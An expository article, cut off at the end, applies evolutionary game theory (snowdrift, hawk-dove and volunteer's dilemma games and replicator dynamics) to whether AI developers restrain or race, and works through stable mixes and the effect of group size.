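# Evolutionary models of restraint and racing in many-player snowdrift games

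## The snowdrift game and how a population learns

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the payoff to each depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal fights, and economists later applied it to people and firms. Some of the companies and states that develop advanced AI might hold back, by slowing down or paying for safety, while others race. The theory can also be used to study whether that division would last or one behaviour would eventually drive out the other.

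The answer depends on what a developer earns in each situation and on how developers come to change course. The snowdrift game is a standard model of those earnings. Every player gains if someone bears a cost, but each would rather someone else bore it. Here, restrainers are players who bear the cost and racers are players who don't; researchers call them cooperators and defectors. Games with many players need longer lists of payoffs, but the two-player game already shows the main result, which is that a population can stay divided between restrainers and racers, in a ratio that depends on the cost and the benefit.

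### Two drivers in the snow

The snowdrift game gets its name from a story about two drivers who are heading home in a blizzard and get stuck on either side of a snowdrift. In the version on EvoLudo, a website of tutorials on evolutionary games, each driver can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the whole drift alone reduces the shoveller's payoff by c, which is less than b. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, both get home, but the shoveller gets b − c while the other gets the full b. If neither shovels, both stay stuck and get 0.

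A driver's best move therefore depends on what the other driver does. If the other driver shovels, staying in the car is better, since b is greater than b − c/2. If the other driver stays in the car, shovelling is better, since b − c may be small but is greater than zero.

Doebeli and Hauert (2005) compare the snowdrift game with the prisoner's dilemma, the better-known model of cooperation, in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*. In their prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the snowdrift game, a restrainer always bears the whole cost c, and the benefit b goes only to the other player. The numbers below are for b = 4 and c = 2.

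| Player | Other player | Snowdrift | Example | Prisoner's dilemma | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Restrains | b | 4 | b | 4 |
| Restrains | Restrains | b − c/2 | 3 | b − c | 2 |
| Restrains | Races | b − c | 2 | −c | −2 |
| Races | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both games, racing against a restrainer gives the highest payoff and mutual restraint the second highest. The games differ in the order of the bottom two outcomes. The worst outcome for a player is restraining alone in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing in the snowdrift game. This changes the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns 2 more whatever the other player does, so restraint never becomes established. In the snowdrift game, a lone restrainer among racers does better than they do.

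The swap happens because restrainers get a share of what they provide. EvoLudo's biological example is yeast. A foraging cell uses its own resources to secrete an enzyme that releases food for itself and its neighbours, and a cell with no productive neighbours to exploit is better off making the enzyme itself. If c rises above b but stays below 2b, a lone shoveller makes a loss and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though two shovellers would still gain. Which game the drivers are in therefore depends on the values of b and c.

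Political scientists and economists usually call this structure chicken, and biologists call it hawk-dove. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and they crash if neither does. In hawk-dove, two animals contest a resource worth V. In the version Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) gave in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, two animals that only display get V/2 each on average. An animal that escalates against a displaying one gets V, and the other gets 0. Two that escalate get (V − D)/2 each on average, where D is the loss from injury. They found that when D exceeds V, animals in the stable outcome escalate with probability V/D.

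The hawk-dove game is mathematically equivalent to the snowdrift game. Adding (D − V)/2 to every hawk-dove payoff gives exactly the snowdrift payoffs with b = (V + D)/2 and c = V, and it doesn't change how the strategies compare. The games still differ in what restraint means. A shoveller produces something that both players use, whereas a dove or a swerving driver only gives way. A developer that pays for safety research looks more like the shoveller, and one that lets a rival launch first looks more like the dove.

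### The replicator equation

Payoffs alone do not determine how a population changes. That takes a rule for how behaviour responds to payoffs, and Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the one that most later work starts from. They let the number of players using each strategy grow at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff. A strategy's share of the population then rises only if its users multiply faster than the average player, and falls if they multiply more slowly. With x for the share of restrainers,

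dx/dt = x (f_restrain − f_average)

where dx/dt is the speed at which the share changes and each f is an average payoff at the current mix. When there are only two strategies, f_average equals x · f_restrain + (1 − x) · f_race, and substituting this gives a more convenient form:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_restrain − f_race)

The last bracket sets the direction of change, so the share of restrainers grows when they earn more than racers and shrinks when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone behaves alike.

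This equation can describe learning as well as births and deaths. Taylor and Jonker allowed for both offspring that inherit their parents' strategy and individuals that switch to whatever is doing well. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a survey of the field's mathematics, derived the same equation from a rule of imitation. Players occasionally compare their earnings with those of another player picked at random. If the other earns more, the first player adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. This also explains the factor x(1 − x), because players can only change when they observe someone with a different strategy, and such encounters are most common in an evenly divided population.

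### Where the mix settles

If partners meet at random, the chance of meeting a restrainer is x. The average payoffs in the snowdrift game are then

f_restrain = x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c)

f_race = xb

and the difference between them simplifies to

f_restrain − f_race = (b − c) − x(b − c/2).

This is a straight line that starts above zero and falls as restrainers become more common. It crosses zero at

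x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2),

which is the stable mix. (Doebeli and Hauert write it as 1 − c/(2b − c), the same quantity.) With b = 4 and c = 2, so that the cost is half the benefit, x* is two thirds.

If the share of restrainers drops to one half, restrainers average 2.5 and racers 2, so players copy restrainers and the share climbs. If it rises to 80 per cent, restrainers average 2.8 and racers 3.2, so the share falls. Racers keep meeting each other when restrainers are scarce, and then nobody clears the snow, but they nearly always find someone to do the work when restrainers are plentiful. An EvoLudo simulation that begins with very few racers ends with roughly 40 per cent restrainers, the mix the formula gives when the cost is three quarters of the benefit.

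The population also stays at x = 0 or x = 1 once there, since with only one strategy present there is nothing else to copy. But a single deviant is enough to move it away from either state, because the deviant earns more than everyone else. In the example, a lone restrainer earns 2 among racers who earn 0, and a lone racer earns 4 among restrainers who earn 3. From any starting share strictly between 0 and 1, the population moves to x*.

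The denominator, b − c/2, equals (b − c) + c/2. The first term is a player's gain from restraining against a racer, and the second is the gain from racing against a restrainer. The stable share of restrainers is the first gain divided by the sum of both. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) gives the same result for any two-player, two-strategy game in which both gains are positive. The share that restrains falls from about 86 per cent when the cost is a quarter of the benefit to about 18 per cent when it is nine tenths.

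Here r means the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, so the stable mix is (1 − r)/(1 − r/2). Some of the literature, including EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, uses r for c/(2b − c), which makes the stable mix 1 − r. In the example with b = 4 and c = 2, the first r is one half and the second is one third, so putting one in the other's formula gives the wrong share.

A stable mix can give the population a lower average payoff than full restraint would. In any pair with at least one restrainer, both players get the benefit and the pair pays c in total, so only pairs in which both race go without the benefit. The population's average payoff is therefore (b − c/2) multiplied by the share of pairs with at least one restrainer, 1 − (1 − x)². At two thirds restraint, both players race in one pair in nine, and the average payoff is about 2.67, against 3 if everyone restrained. Doebeli and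 Hauert class the game as a social dilemma for this reason, even though restraint survives in it.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The idea of stability used here predates the equation. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death and why, for instance, male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly one that no rare alternative can outperform when most of the population adopts it.

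In their exact definition, E(J, I) is the payoff to a player of strategy J who meets a player of strategy I. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J). The second condition covers a newcomer that does as well as the residents while it is rare. To keep it from spreading, the residents must do better against the newcomer than it does against its own kind.

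In the snowdrift game, neither "always restrain" nor "always race" passes the test, because racing scores higher against a player who always restrains and restraining scores higher against one who always races. "Restrain with probability x*" does pass. Restraining and racing score the same against such a player, so the first comparison is a tie for every possible newcomer. In the second, if the newcomer restrains with some other probability q, the resident scores (b − c/2)(x* − q)² more against the newcomer than the newcomer scores against itself, which is positive whether q is above or below x*. Taylor and Jonker noted that this test and stability under their equation always agree when there are two pure strategies, but can disagree when there are three or more.

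This kind of stability is always relative to a particular list of alternative strategies. Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests among five strategies, including "Mouse", which never uses dangerous tactics, and "Hawk", which always does. The average payoffs for these two follow the snowdrift ranking, with 80 for Hawk against Mouse, 29 for Mouse against Mouse, 19.5 for Mouse against Hawk, and −19.5 for Hawk against Hawk. With only these two strategies, the formula for the mix gives about 43 per cent Mice. But the simulation also included "Retaliator", which usually uses dangerous tactics only when its opponent does, and "Prober-Retaliator", which does the same but occasionally tests its opponent. Maynard Smith and Price expected those two to make up most of the population, with Hawks and Mice rare. A developer that holds back only as long as its rivals do would be a third strategy of this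 sort, which the two-thirds result does not cover.

### Two readings of "two thirds restrain"

When two thirds of a population restrain, every player may be restraining at random on two occasions out of three, or two thirds of the players may always restrain while the rest always race. Maynard Smith and Price mentioned both possibilities, and Taylor and Jonker treated them alike in their mathematics. If players meet at random, both cases give the same average payoff and the same share of stuck pairs. Among actual developers the difference would be large, because in the second case the same ones would race year after year and an observer could identify them.

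A little noise can break the equivalence. Martins and Vicente (2007), in *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies*, started a simulated population of fixed types at the stable mix, with b = 4 and c = 2, and added a single player who restrained at random with probability two thirds. Under the plain replicator equation, the newcomer neither gains nor loses. When they added a little random noise to how payoffs turn into growth, the randomisers gradually took over and the fixed types died out.

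The reason is the same squared term as before. Whenever noise pushes the overall share of restraint from x* to some other value x, in either direction, a randomiser earns (b − c/2)(x* − x)² more than the average player until the balance returns. This advantage is tiny, about a tenth of one per cent of the average payoff if the share is off by three percentage points. Over evolutionary time it can be enough for randomisers to replace fixed types, but a population that has only a few rounds to adjust could keep its fixed types throughout.

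### What the equation takes for granted

The replicator equation makes three assumptions, which AI developers may or may not meet. It treats x as a smoothly changing quantity, which, as Hofbauer and Sigmund point out, means assuming an infinitely large population or reading x as an average over many populations. It assumes that players meet at random, so restrainers are no more likely than racers to meet a restrainer. It also assumes that more successful strategies spread, through imitation or reproduction, in proportion to the payoff difference. Under this rule, a strategy that nobody uses can never appear, however high its payoff would be.

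The two-player result also assumes that the players cannot tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith and Parker examined what happens when they can, for instance when both know who reached the resource first, even if arriving first brings no advantage in strength or in the value of winning. The random mix is then no longer stable, and a convention replaces it, either "escalate if first, retreat if second" or the reverse. Either convention is stable once established. In the snowdrift game, this means the driver in one role always shovels and the driver in the other never does. Every pair gets home, and the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3, though those who shovel earn only 2 while the others earn 4.

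## Writing the payoffs and checking that they make a snowdrift game

When more than two players meet, each player's payoff can depend on how many of the others restrain. For example, a second shoveller saves the first one half the work, but a third saves each of them only another sixth. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) points out that no combination of two-player games reproduces such uneven steps. A modeller therefore has to write down the payoffs for every possible number of restrainers. The modeller can then often tell whether a stable mix exists by counting the plus and minus signs in a list made from those payoffs, without solving any equation.

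### From payoffs to gains

Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, imagine a snowdrift at a crossroads where n drivers meet. Here n is the group size, the number of players in one game. As in the two-driver game, one shoveller is enough to clear the road, and those who shovel split the cost c equally. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2008) had analysed the same payoffs in *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*. For five drivers, with b = 4 and c = 2 as before, they are:

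| Other restrainers | Restrainer's payoff | Racer's payoff | Gain from restraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 |

The last column is the gain sequence. Its entry d_k is what a player gains by restraining instead of racing when k of the others restrain. In this game, d_0 = b − c and d_k = −c/(k + 1) for k ≥ 1, so the sequence is b − c, −c/2, −c/3, …, −c/n.

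Each row compares the same player in two different groups, one with k + 1 restrainers and one with k. This gain from switching is the comparison that matters in a large population with random groups, because restrainers and racers have the same chance of meeting any given mix of other players. Comparing a restrainer with a racer in the same group is misleading. In a group with one restrainer, the restrainer earns 2 and the racers earn 4, so racing looks better. But if the restrainer switched, nobody would clear the road and its payoff would fall to 0. Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, treat the two comparisons as separate conditions. Racers earn more than restrainers in every mixed group of the snowdrift game, yet a player does better by restraining when nobody else would do it in their place.

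Those odds turn the gain sequence into an average gain. If a share x of the population restrains, the chance that exactly k of the n − 1 others restrain is C(n − 1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n − 1 − k), where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k players out of n − 1. Multiplying each d_k by its chance and adding up the results gives the average gain g(x), and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) g(x).

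For two players, g(x) is the straight line from the previous section. For n players, it can be a curve of degree n − 1, and when n is greater than five, there is no general formula for where such a curve crosses zero.

### What the signs show

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) shows that the signs of the gains are often sufficient to determine the number and stability of the rest points of the replicator dynamics. Gains equal to zero are ignored when counting sign changes.

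| Signs of the gains, from no other restrainers to all | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|
| All minus | Everyone races |
| All plus | Everyone restrains |
| Plus, then minus | One stable mix |
| Minus, then plus | Everyone races or everyone restrains, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts |
| Minus, plus, minus | Everyone races, or a stable mix if one exists and the population starts above a tipping point |

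The gains in the five-driver game change sign once, from plus to minus, so the game has exactly one stable mix. This follows because g(x) is a weighted average of the gains. When restrainers are rare, a player almost never meets one, so nearly all the weight falls on the first gain. As restraint spreads, the weight moves steadily towards the later gains, until nearly all of it falls on the last when almost everyone restrains. The average gain is about 0.99 when 10 per cent restrain and about −0.53 when half do, so the share of restrainers in the stable mix is between 10 and 50 per cent.

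A little algebra shows why the average cannot turn positive again. Let z be x/(1 − x), the number of restrainers per racer. Dividing g(x) by (1 − x)^4, which is always positive, leaves

2 − 4z − 4z² − 2z³ − 0.4z⁴.

As z grows from zero, the terms being subtracted grow from zero without limit, so the total passes through zero exactly once.

For longer patterns, the same division produces a polynomial whose coefficients have the signs of the gains. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of crossings equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number. One change therefore always gives one crossing, but two changes can give two crossings or none. *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) includes a three-player game with gains of 1, −0.25 and 0.5. A player who knew that exactly one of the others would restrain would rather race. But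 this happens at most half the time, and the average gain is positive at every x, so restraint takes over completely.

Peña and Nöldeke use the sign patterns to define many-player versions of familiar games. A pattern of all minuses is a prisoner's dilemma, a single change from plus to minus is a snowdrift game, and a single change from minus to plus is a stag hunt. For an action to count as restraint, they also require that everyone is better off when all players choose it than when all race, and that one more player choosing it never hurts any other player and sometimes helps. A modeller should check these conditions first, because a change from plus to minus shows only that each action does better when it is rare.

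### One restrainer is enough

Zheng and colleagues modelled jobs such as building a bridge for a small remote community or cleaning a dormitory, where everyone benefits and those willing to work divide the labour. Whoever does the job alone gains b − c. Anyone who joins in later only takes on part of the cost, so every later gain is negative. The game is therefore a snowdrift game for any group size as long as b exceeds c. If c exceeds b, the first gain is also negative, and racing takes over.

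In the volunteer's dilemma, the cost can't be divided, so each restrainer bears the full c however many others restrain. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) gives the examples of getting up at night to calm a crying baby and of an animal that draws a predator's attention by raising the alarm. The gain from restraint is now b − c if nobody else restrains and −c otherwise, or 2, −2, −2, −2, −2 in the numerical example. The signs are the same as with a shared cost, so there is again exactly one stable mix. Peña and colleagues showed that this holds for every schedule of positive costs, provided that a lone restrainer's cost is below b. A modeller who is unsure how developers would share the cost can therefore still be sure that a stable mix exists, though the proportion of restrainers in it will depend on how they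 share it.

The two versions differ more in what would be best for the group. With a shared cost, five drivers earn 18 in total whether one of them shovels or all do. With a fixed cost, they earn 18 if one shovels but only 10 if all do, because the four extra shovelers add costs without adding any benefit. Peña and Nöldeke proved that full restraint does not maximise the average payoff in the fixed-cost game. They also proved that the stable mix of any snowdrift game, as they define it, contains less restraint than the share that would maximise the average payoff, so evolution produces too much racing even where some is desirable.

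AI companies that develop a safety technique together could share its cost. The revenue a company loses by delaying a product looks more like a fixed cost, since the company loses its own sales whether or not a rival also waits.

### A prisoner's dilemma fails the test

Suppose instead that the group plays a standard public goods game, in which each restrainer gives up 2 to create a benefit of 4 that the whole group shares equally. In a group of five, a restrainer gets back 0.8 from its own contribution, so it loses 1.2 by restraining. This loss is the same however many others restrain, and the gain sequence is therefore −1.2 five times. Because the sequence never changes sign, there is no stable mix and racing takes over, even though everyone would get 2 under full restraint and 0 under universal racing.

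In both this public goods game and the snowdrift game, everyone enjoys the good, and a restrainer would like others to make the sacrifice. The games differ in how much benefit one more restrainer adds. If all players get the same benefit, each gain equals the extra benefit a player receives because of its own restraint, minus what it gives up by restraining. That extra benefit is always 0.8 in the public goods game, while in the snowdrift game it is 4 for the first restrainer and 0 for any later one.

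Between these extremes, whether the game is a snowdrift game depends on the shape of the benefit. Peña and Nöldeke analyze the possible shapes when the cost per restrainer is fixed. If each additional restrainer adds less than the one before, the gain from restraining falls as more others restrain, and the game is a snowdrift game whenever the first contribution is worth more than its cost and the last is worth less. For example, suppose adopting a safety measure costs 2, and the first developer to adopt it makes every developer better off by 3, the second by 1.5 and later ones by less. The gains are then 1 for the first adopter, −0.5 for the second and negative for the rest. If each restrainer adds more than the one before, the gain rises and can change sign only from negative to positive.

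### When it takes several restrainers

Some tasks are too big for one player. Souza and colleagues give the examples of an Amish community building a church and neighbours stacking sandbags before a flood. In their model, the task needs at least M restrainers. If k players restrain and k is at least M, everyone gets b and each restrainer contributes c/k. If fewer than M restrain, nobody benefits and each restrainer still loses c/M, the most it would have had to contribute to a successful effort.

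The gains start at −c/M, because a restrainer with too few companions loses c/M and gets no benefit. When exactly M − 1 others restrain, the next one completes the effort and gains b − c/M. When M or more others restrain, the gains are negative again because the effort succeeds without another restrainer. For five players with M = 3, b = 4 and c = 2, the sequence is −0.67, −0.67, 3.33, −0.5, −0.4. This pattern of negative, positive, then negative gains combines a stag hunt with a snowdrift game, and Peña and Nöldeke suggest the name "stagdrift".

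Souza and colleagues proved that the outcome, for M greater than 1 and less than n, depends on a critical ratio of cost to benefit. Below it there are two crossings. The lower one is a tipping point: if the share of restrainers starts beneath it, restraint dies out. The upper one is a stable mix. Above the critical ratio there is no crossing, and the population ends up racing wherever it starts. Solving their equation for groups of five gives these values, with the first two columns of results again for b = 4 and c = 2:

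| Restrainers needed (M) | Tipping point | Stable mix | Critical cost-to-benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 59% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 21% | 83% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 37% | 97% | 1.81 |

A more demanding task therefore makes restraint harder to establish but supports more of it once established. A mix of restraining and racing can survive even when the whole cost exceeds the benefit to any one player, because at least M restrainers divide that cost. If all n players are needed, the last minus disappears and the game becomes a pure stag hunt, in which the population ends up either all restraining or all racing.

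The first few minus signs come from failed efforts, and they appear whenever a failed effort has any cost. Peña and colleagues extended the result to any set of positive costs. But if restrainers bear a cost only when enough join, the first gains are zero instead of negative. Zeros don't count as signs, so for M below n the pattern becomes plus, then minus, and the tipping point disappears. Peña and colleagues point to economic models with this feature. A pledge by AI developers that takes effect only once enough have signed would have the same structure. Restraint would still spread very slowly from a low level under the replicator equation, because a group with exactly M − 1 other signatories would be rare.

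Chen, Gross and Dieckmann studied a reward split equally among the restrainers in a group. They started from the threshold game with a fixed cost, in which universal racing is a "defection trap", meaning that a population without restrainers stays that way even when a stable mix exists. The reward adds its full amount to the gain from restraining alone, half that amount to the gain when one other player restrains, a third when two others do, and so on. Once the full reward exceeds the cost to one restrainer, the gain from restraining alone becomes positive and universal racing is no longer stable. With a somewhat larger reward, the population can have two stable mixes, one with few restrainers and one with many. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann found that a large enough reward leaves only one stable mix, and that the reward needed is often small compared with the total cost if everyone restrained.

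### Restraint as giving way

The snowdrift game and the hawk-dove game are equivalent with two players. They differ with more players, because the snowdrift game is about sharing a job and the hawk-dove game is about dividing a prize. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) models n animals competing for a resource worth R. If all are doves, each gets R/n. If there is at least one hawk, the doves are driven away and get nothing. A lone hawk takes the whole resource. If there are several hawks, they fight, and each gets (R − (h − 1)c_H)/h, where h is the number of hawks and c_H sets the cost of injury.

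Here the racers bear the cost, and they bear it only when they meet each other. Setting R = 2 and c_H = 6 reproduces the two-player snowdrift example exactly, with gains of 2 and −1. In a group of five, the same numbers lead to very different sequences:

| Other restrainers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from shovelling (shared cost) | 2 | −1 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Gain from being a dove | 4.4 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 | −1.6 |

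Both sequences change once from plus to minus, so both games have one stable mix. But a player does better by shovelling only when nobody else shovels, and does better as a dove unless everybody else is a dove. Larger groups therefore have a smaller share of shovellers but a larger share of doves. Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found this increase in doves.

The hawk-dove game passes the test only if fighting is costly enough. When all the others are hawks, a dove avoids a fight in which the average hawk would get (R − (n − 1)c_H)/n. If c_H is greater than R/(n − 1), that amount is negative, so the first gain is positive. Below this critical value, all the gains are negative and hawks take over; exactly at it, the first gain is zero. In a second version of the model, doves can drive the hawks off if there are enough of them, which brings back tipping points and, for some costs, lets doves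 take over completely.

Broom and colleagues draw a related distinction between public goods dilemmas, in which an extra restrainer can benefit the group, and commons dilemmas, in which an extra player of either type never does. A new company that funds safety research fits the first case, while one that only competes less aggressively fits the second, because it still takes a share of the market.

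Racing can also become less worthwhile as more players race, even without any fighting. Peña and Nöldeke analyse congestion games, in which an activity becomes less valuable with every player who takes part, while staying out earns a fixed amount. If a market is profitable for a few entrants but not for all, entering is better than staying out when most others stay out, but worse when most others enter. The gain from entering therefore again changes sign once, from plus to minus, as the number of other entrants rises.

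### Three questions about AI developers

To decide which of these games AI developers are playing, a modeller needs to answer three questions.

Whether one restrainer can secure the good depends on what the good is. If it is a safety technique that one developer can work out and publish for everyone's use, one restrainer may be enough, and the signs are plus, then minus. If the good is a slower race, one developer's pause may achieve little while the others carry on. When several developers must pause, but not all, the signs are minus, plus, minus. If any single racer could cause the disaster that restraint is meant to prevent, every developer must show restraint. The only plus then comes at the end, so a stable division into restrainers and racers is impossible.

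When one restrainer is enough, sharing the cost changes the size of the gains from restraint but none of their signs. When several are needed, it can change the most important sign, that of the gain to the restrainer who completes the effort. This restrainer gains b − c/M if the cost is shared and b − c if each restrainer bears the full cost. With b = 4, c = 4.8 and M = 3, the gain is 2.4 with a shared cost and −0.8 without. In a group of five, the shared-cost version has a stable mix of restraint and racing because the cost-to-benefit ratio of 1.2 is below the critical value of 1.24. If each restrainer bears the full cost, all the gains are negative and racing takes over.

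The first gain is positive if a lone restrainer earns more than it would by racing along with everyone else. What its rivals earn while it holds back does not enter the comparison. The sign of this gain is also a separate question from whether one restrainer secures the good. A developer that slows down alone might come out ahead without slowing the race, for instance by avoiding a costly accident of its own. Another might secure the good for everyone and still lose, because the cost exceeds its own share of the benefit.

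If a lone restrainer is better off than it would be racing, universal racing is unstable. There is then at least one stable mix of restraint and racing as long as the last developer still racing would lose by joining the others in restraint. If that developer would gain, full restraint is stable. If a lone restrainer is worse off, rare restrainers die out, and restraint can last only if switching to it becomes beneficial when more developers restrain and enough of them restrain from the start.

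## Computing the stable mix and its change with group size

A change from plus to minus in the gain sequence guarantees a stable mix, but the share of players who restrain in that mix depends heavily on group size. When the cost is half the benefit, two thirds of players restrain in groups of two, about a quarter in groups of five and about an eighth in groups of ten. The share drops so steeply that larger groups are more likely to contain no restrainer.

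### The equation for a shared cost

For the crossroads game with a shared cost, Zheng and colleagues found the stable mix by averaging the payoffs over every possible group. Simple bookkeeping gives the same averages.

A racer gets b unless none of the n − 1 other players restrains, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(n − 1). So

f_race = b − b(1 − x)^(n − 1).

A restrainer always gets b, because it does the job itself if nobody else will, but it pays part of the cost. To find how much it pays on average, start with the whole group. The group pays c if it contains at least one restrainer and nothing otherwise, so its average bill is c[1 − (1 − x)^n], or one nth of that per player. Racers pay none of this. Since only a share x of players restrain, the average restrainer pays the per-player bill divided by x:

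f_restrain = b − c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx).

In the stable mix the two payoffs are equal, which means that

b(1 − x)^(n − 1) = c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx).

On the left is what a racer loses on average by getting stuck, and on the right is what a restrainer loses by shovelling. Multiplying both sides by nx, dividing by b and writing r for c/b gives the equation of Zheng and colleagues:

r(1 − x)^n + nx(1 − x)^(n − 1) − r = 0.

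For n = 2, the equation reduces to the formula for two drivers, x* = (1 − r)/(1 − r/2). x = 0 is also a solution, but only because multiplying by nx introduced it. The sign rule guarantees exactly one other solution between 0 and 1, which is the stable mix.

Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, had already derived the same equation without an evolutionary model. Their players are rational, and each volunteers with a probability such that nobody could do better by behaving differently. They also showed that the equation stays the same if the volunteers draw lots to decide which one bears the whole cost, as long as players care only about their average payoff. Players who dislike risk would volunteer less often under the lottery than under an equal split.

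In the equation, nx(1 − x)^(n − 1) is the chance that a group has exactly one restrainer, and 1 − (1 − x)^n is the chance that it has at least one. In the stable mix, the first divided by the second equals r. If the cost is half the benefit, then in half of the groups that clear the road, a single driver clears it alone, whatever the group size.

### Solving it

It helps to work with the share of racers, q = 1 − x. Dividing the equation by 1 − q removes the unwanted solution and leaves

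n q^(n − 1) = r(1 + q + q² + … + q^(n − 1)).

With three players and r = 0.5, this equation becomes 5q² − q − 1 = 0, so q is about 0.56 and x* is about 0.44. For larger groups, x* can be found quickly by trial and error. In the five-driver game with b = 4 and c = 2, the average gain from restraining is 0.29 when 20 per cent restrain and −0.15 when 30 per cent do. It is practically zero at 26 per cent, so x* is about 0.26.

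The table gives the results for r = 0.5, next to those for the volunteer's dilemma, in which every restrainer pays the full cost.

| Group size | Share who restrain | Average number of restrainers | Chance that nobody restrains | Share who restrain, full cost each | Chance that nobody restrains, full cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
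| 5 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Very large | near 0 | 1.26 | 0.28 | near 0 | 0.50 |

With a shared cost of about half the benefit (r ≈ 0.5), a group has about 1.3 restrainers on average whether it has two members or a thousand. At other ratios, the average changes with group size. When the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the average number of restrainers rises from 1.8 in pairs to 2.3 in groups of five and 2.7 in very large groups. When the cost is four fifths of the benefit, the number falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and then to 0.43.

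Even where the average number of restrainers per group stays steady as group size changes, their distribution does not. A pair can have at most two restrainers, so if the average is 1.33, few pairs can have none. Among groups of ten with the same average, some have three or four restrainers and a quarter have none.

The full-cost version is easier to solve. A restrainer gets b − c whatever the others do, so the two payoffs are equal when b(1 − x)^(n − 1) = c, and

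x* = 1 − r^(1/(n − 1)).

Weesie and Franzen proved that players restrain more often when they share the cost, and that groups then fail less often. Cost sharing multiplies the proportion of restrainers by a factor of more than 1 but less than 2, which is higher for larger groups and higher costs. At r = 0.5, the factor is 1.33 in pairs and about 1.6 in groups of five. Weesie and Franzen also proved that larger groups are more likely to fail, whether or not players share the cost. Each player restrains so much less often in a larger group that the additional players don't make up for it.

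### The simulations

Zheng and colleagues tested their equation on simulated populations of 2,000 and 5,000 players. At each step, the program picked two random players and had each play one game in its own random group. If the second player earned more, the first adopted its strategy with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by b. For groups of two, three, five and ten, the share of restrainers settled close to the equation's solution across the whole range of costs. Further runs with r at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 confirmed that, in large groups, doubling the group size roughly halves the share.

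The agreement is a little surprising because the replicator equation compares average payoffs, whereas each simulated player compared the results of two single games, which depend heavily on luck. Fontanari and Santos, in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, call a firm mathematical justification for the agreement an open problem.

A short argument seems to be enough for this copying rule. Suppose a restrainer and a racer compare results. If the racer did better, the restrainer switches with a probability proportional to the difference, and vice versa. The net flow between the strategies is therefore proportional to the average difference, and good and bad luck cancel out in a large population. They would not cancel in general if the chance of copying were not proportional to the difference.

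All these simulated populations were also much larger than the groups. When a group includes most of the population, the equation needs a correction.

### Very large groups

As n grows, x* shrinks towards zero, but the average number of restrainers, nx*, approaches a fixed value y. In the equation, (1 − y/n)^n then approaches e^(−y), which leaves

r + y = r e^y.

At r = 0.5 the solution is y = 1.26, so the share of restrainers in a large group is about 1.26/n. For ten players this gives 0.126, while the exact share is 0.128. The number of restrainers in a group follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events. The chance that a group has none is e^(−y), or 28 per cent, so even the largest groups succeed 72 per cent of the time.

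Zheng and colleagues also offered a formula that needs no numerical solution:

x* ≈ 2(1 − r)/((n − 1)(2 − r)).

It correctly scales as 1/n in large groups and happens to be exact for n = 2, but its values are too low for larger groups. At r = 0.5, it gives 0.33 for three players, 0.17 for five and 0.07 for ten, while the exact shares are 0.44, 0.26 and 0.13. In very large groups it gives 0.67/n, about half the correct share.

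Zheng and colleagues introduced the error when they simplified the equation by treating x as small and dropping every term beyond x². Those terms depend on powers of nx, which does not become small when n is large. Fontanari and Santos point out that the formula works only when r is close to 1, because then hardly anyone restrains and nx is small. The mistake does not affect the plotted results of Zheng and colleagues, which they calculated from the full equation. A modeller who wants a number for five or ten developers should also use the full equation.

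### Higher payoffs and more frequent failure

One might expect players to be worse off in larger groups, since those groups fail more often. With a shared cost, they are slightly better off. The group's total payoff is nb − c if anyone restrains and zero otherwise, so the average payoff is

(b − c/n)[1 − (1 − x*)^n].

With r = 0.5 and payoffs measured in units of b, it breaks down as follows.

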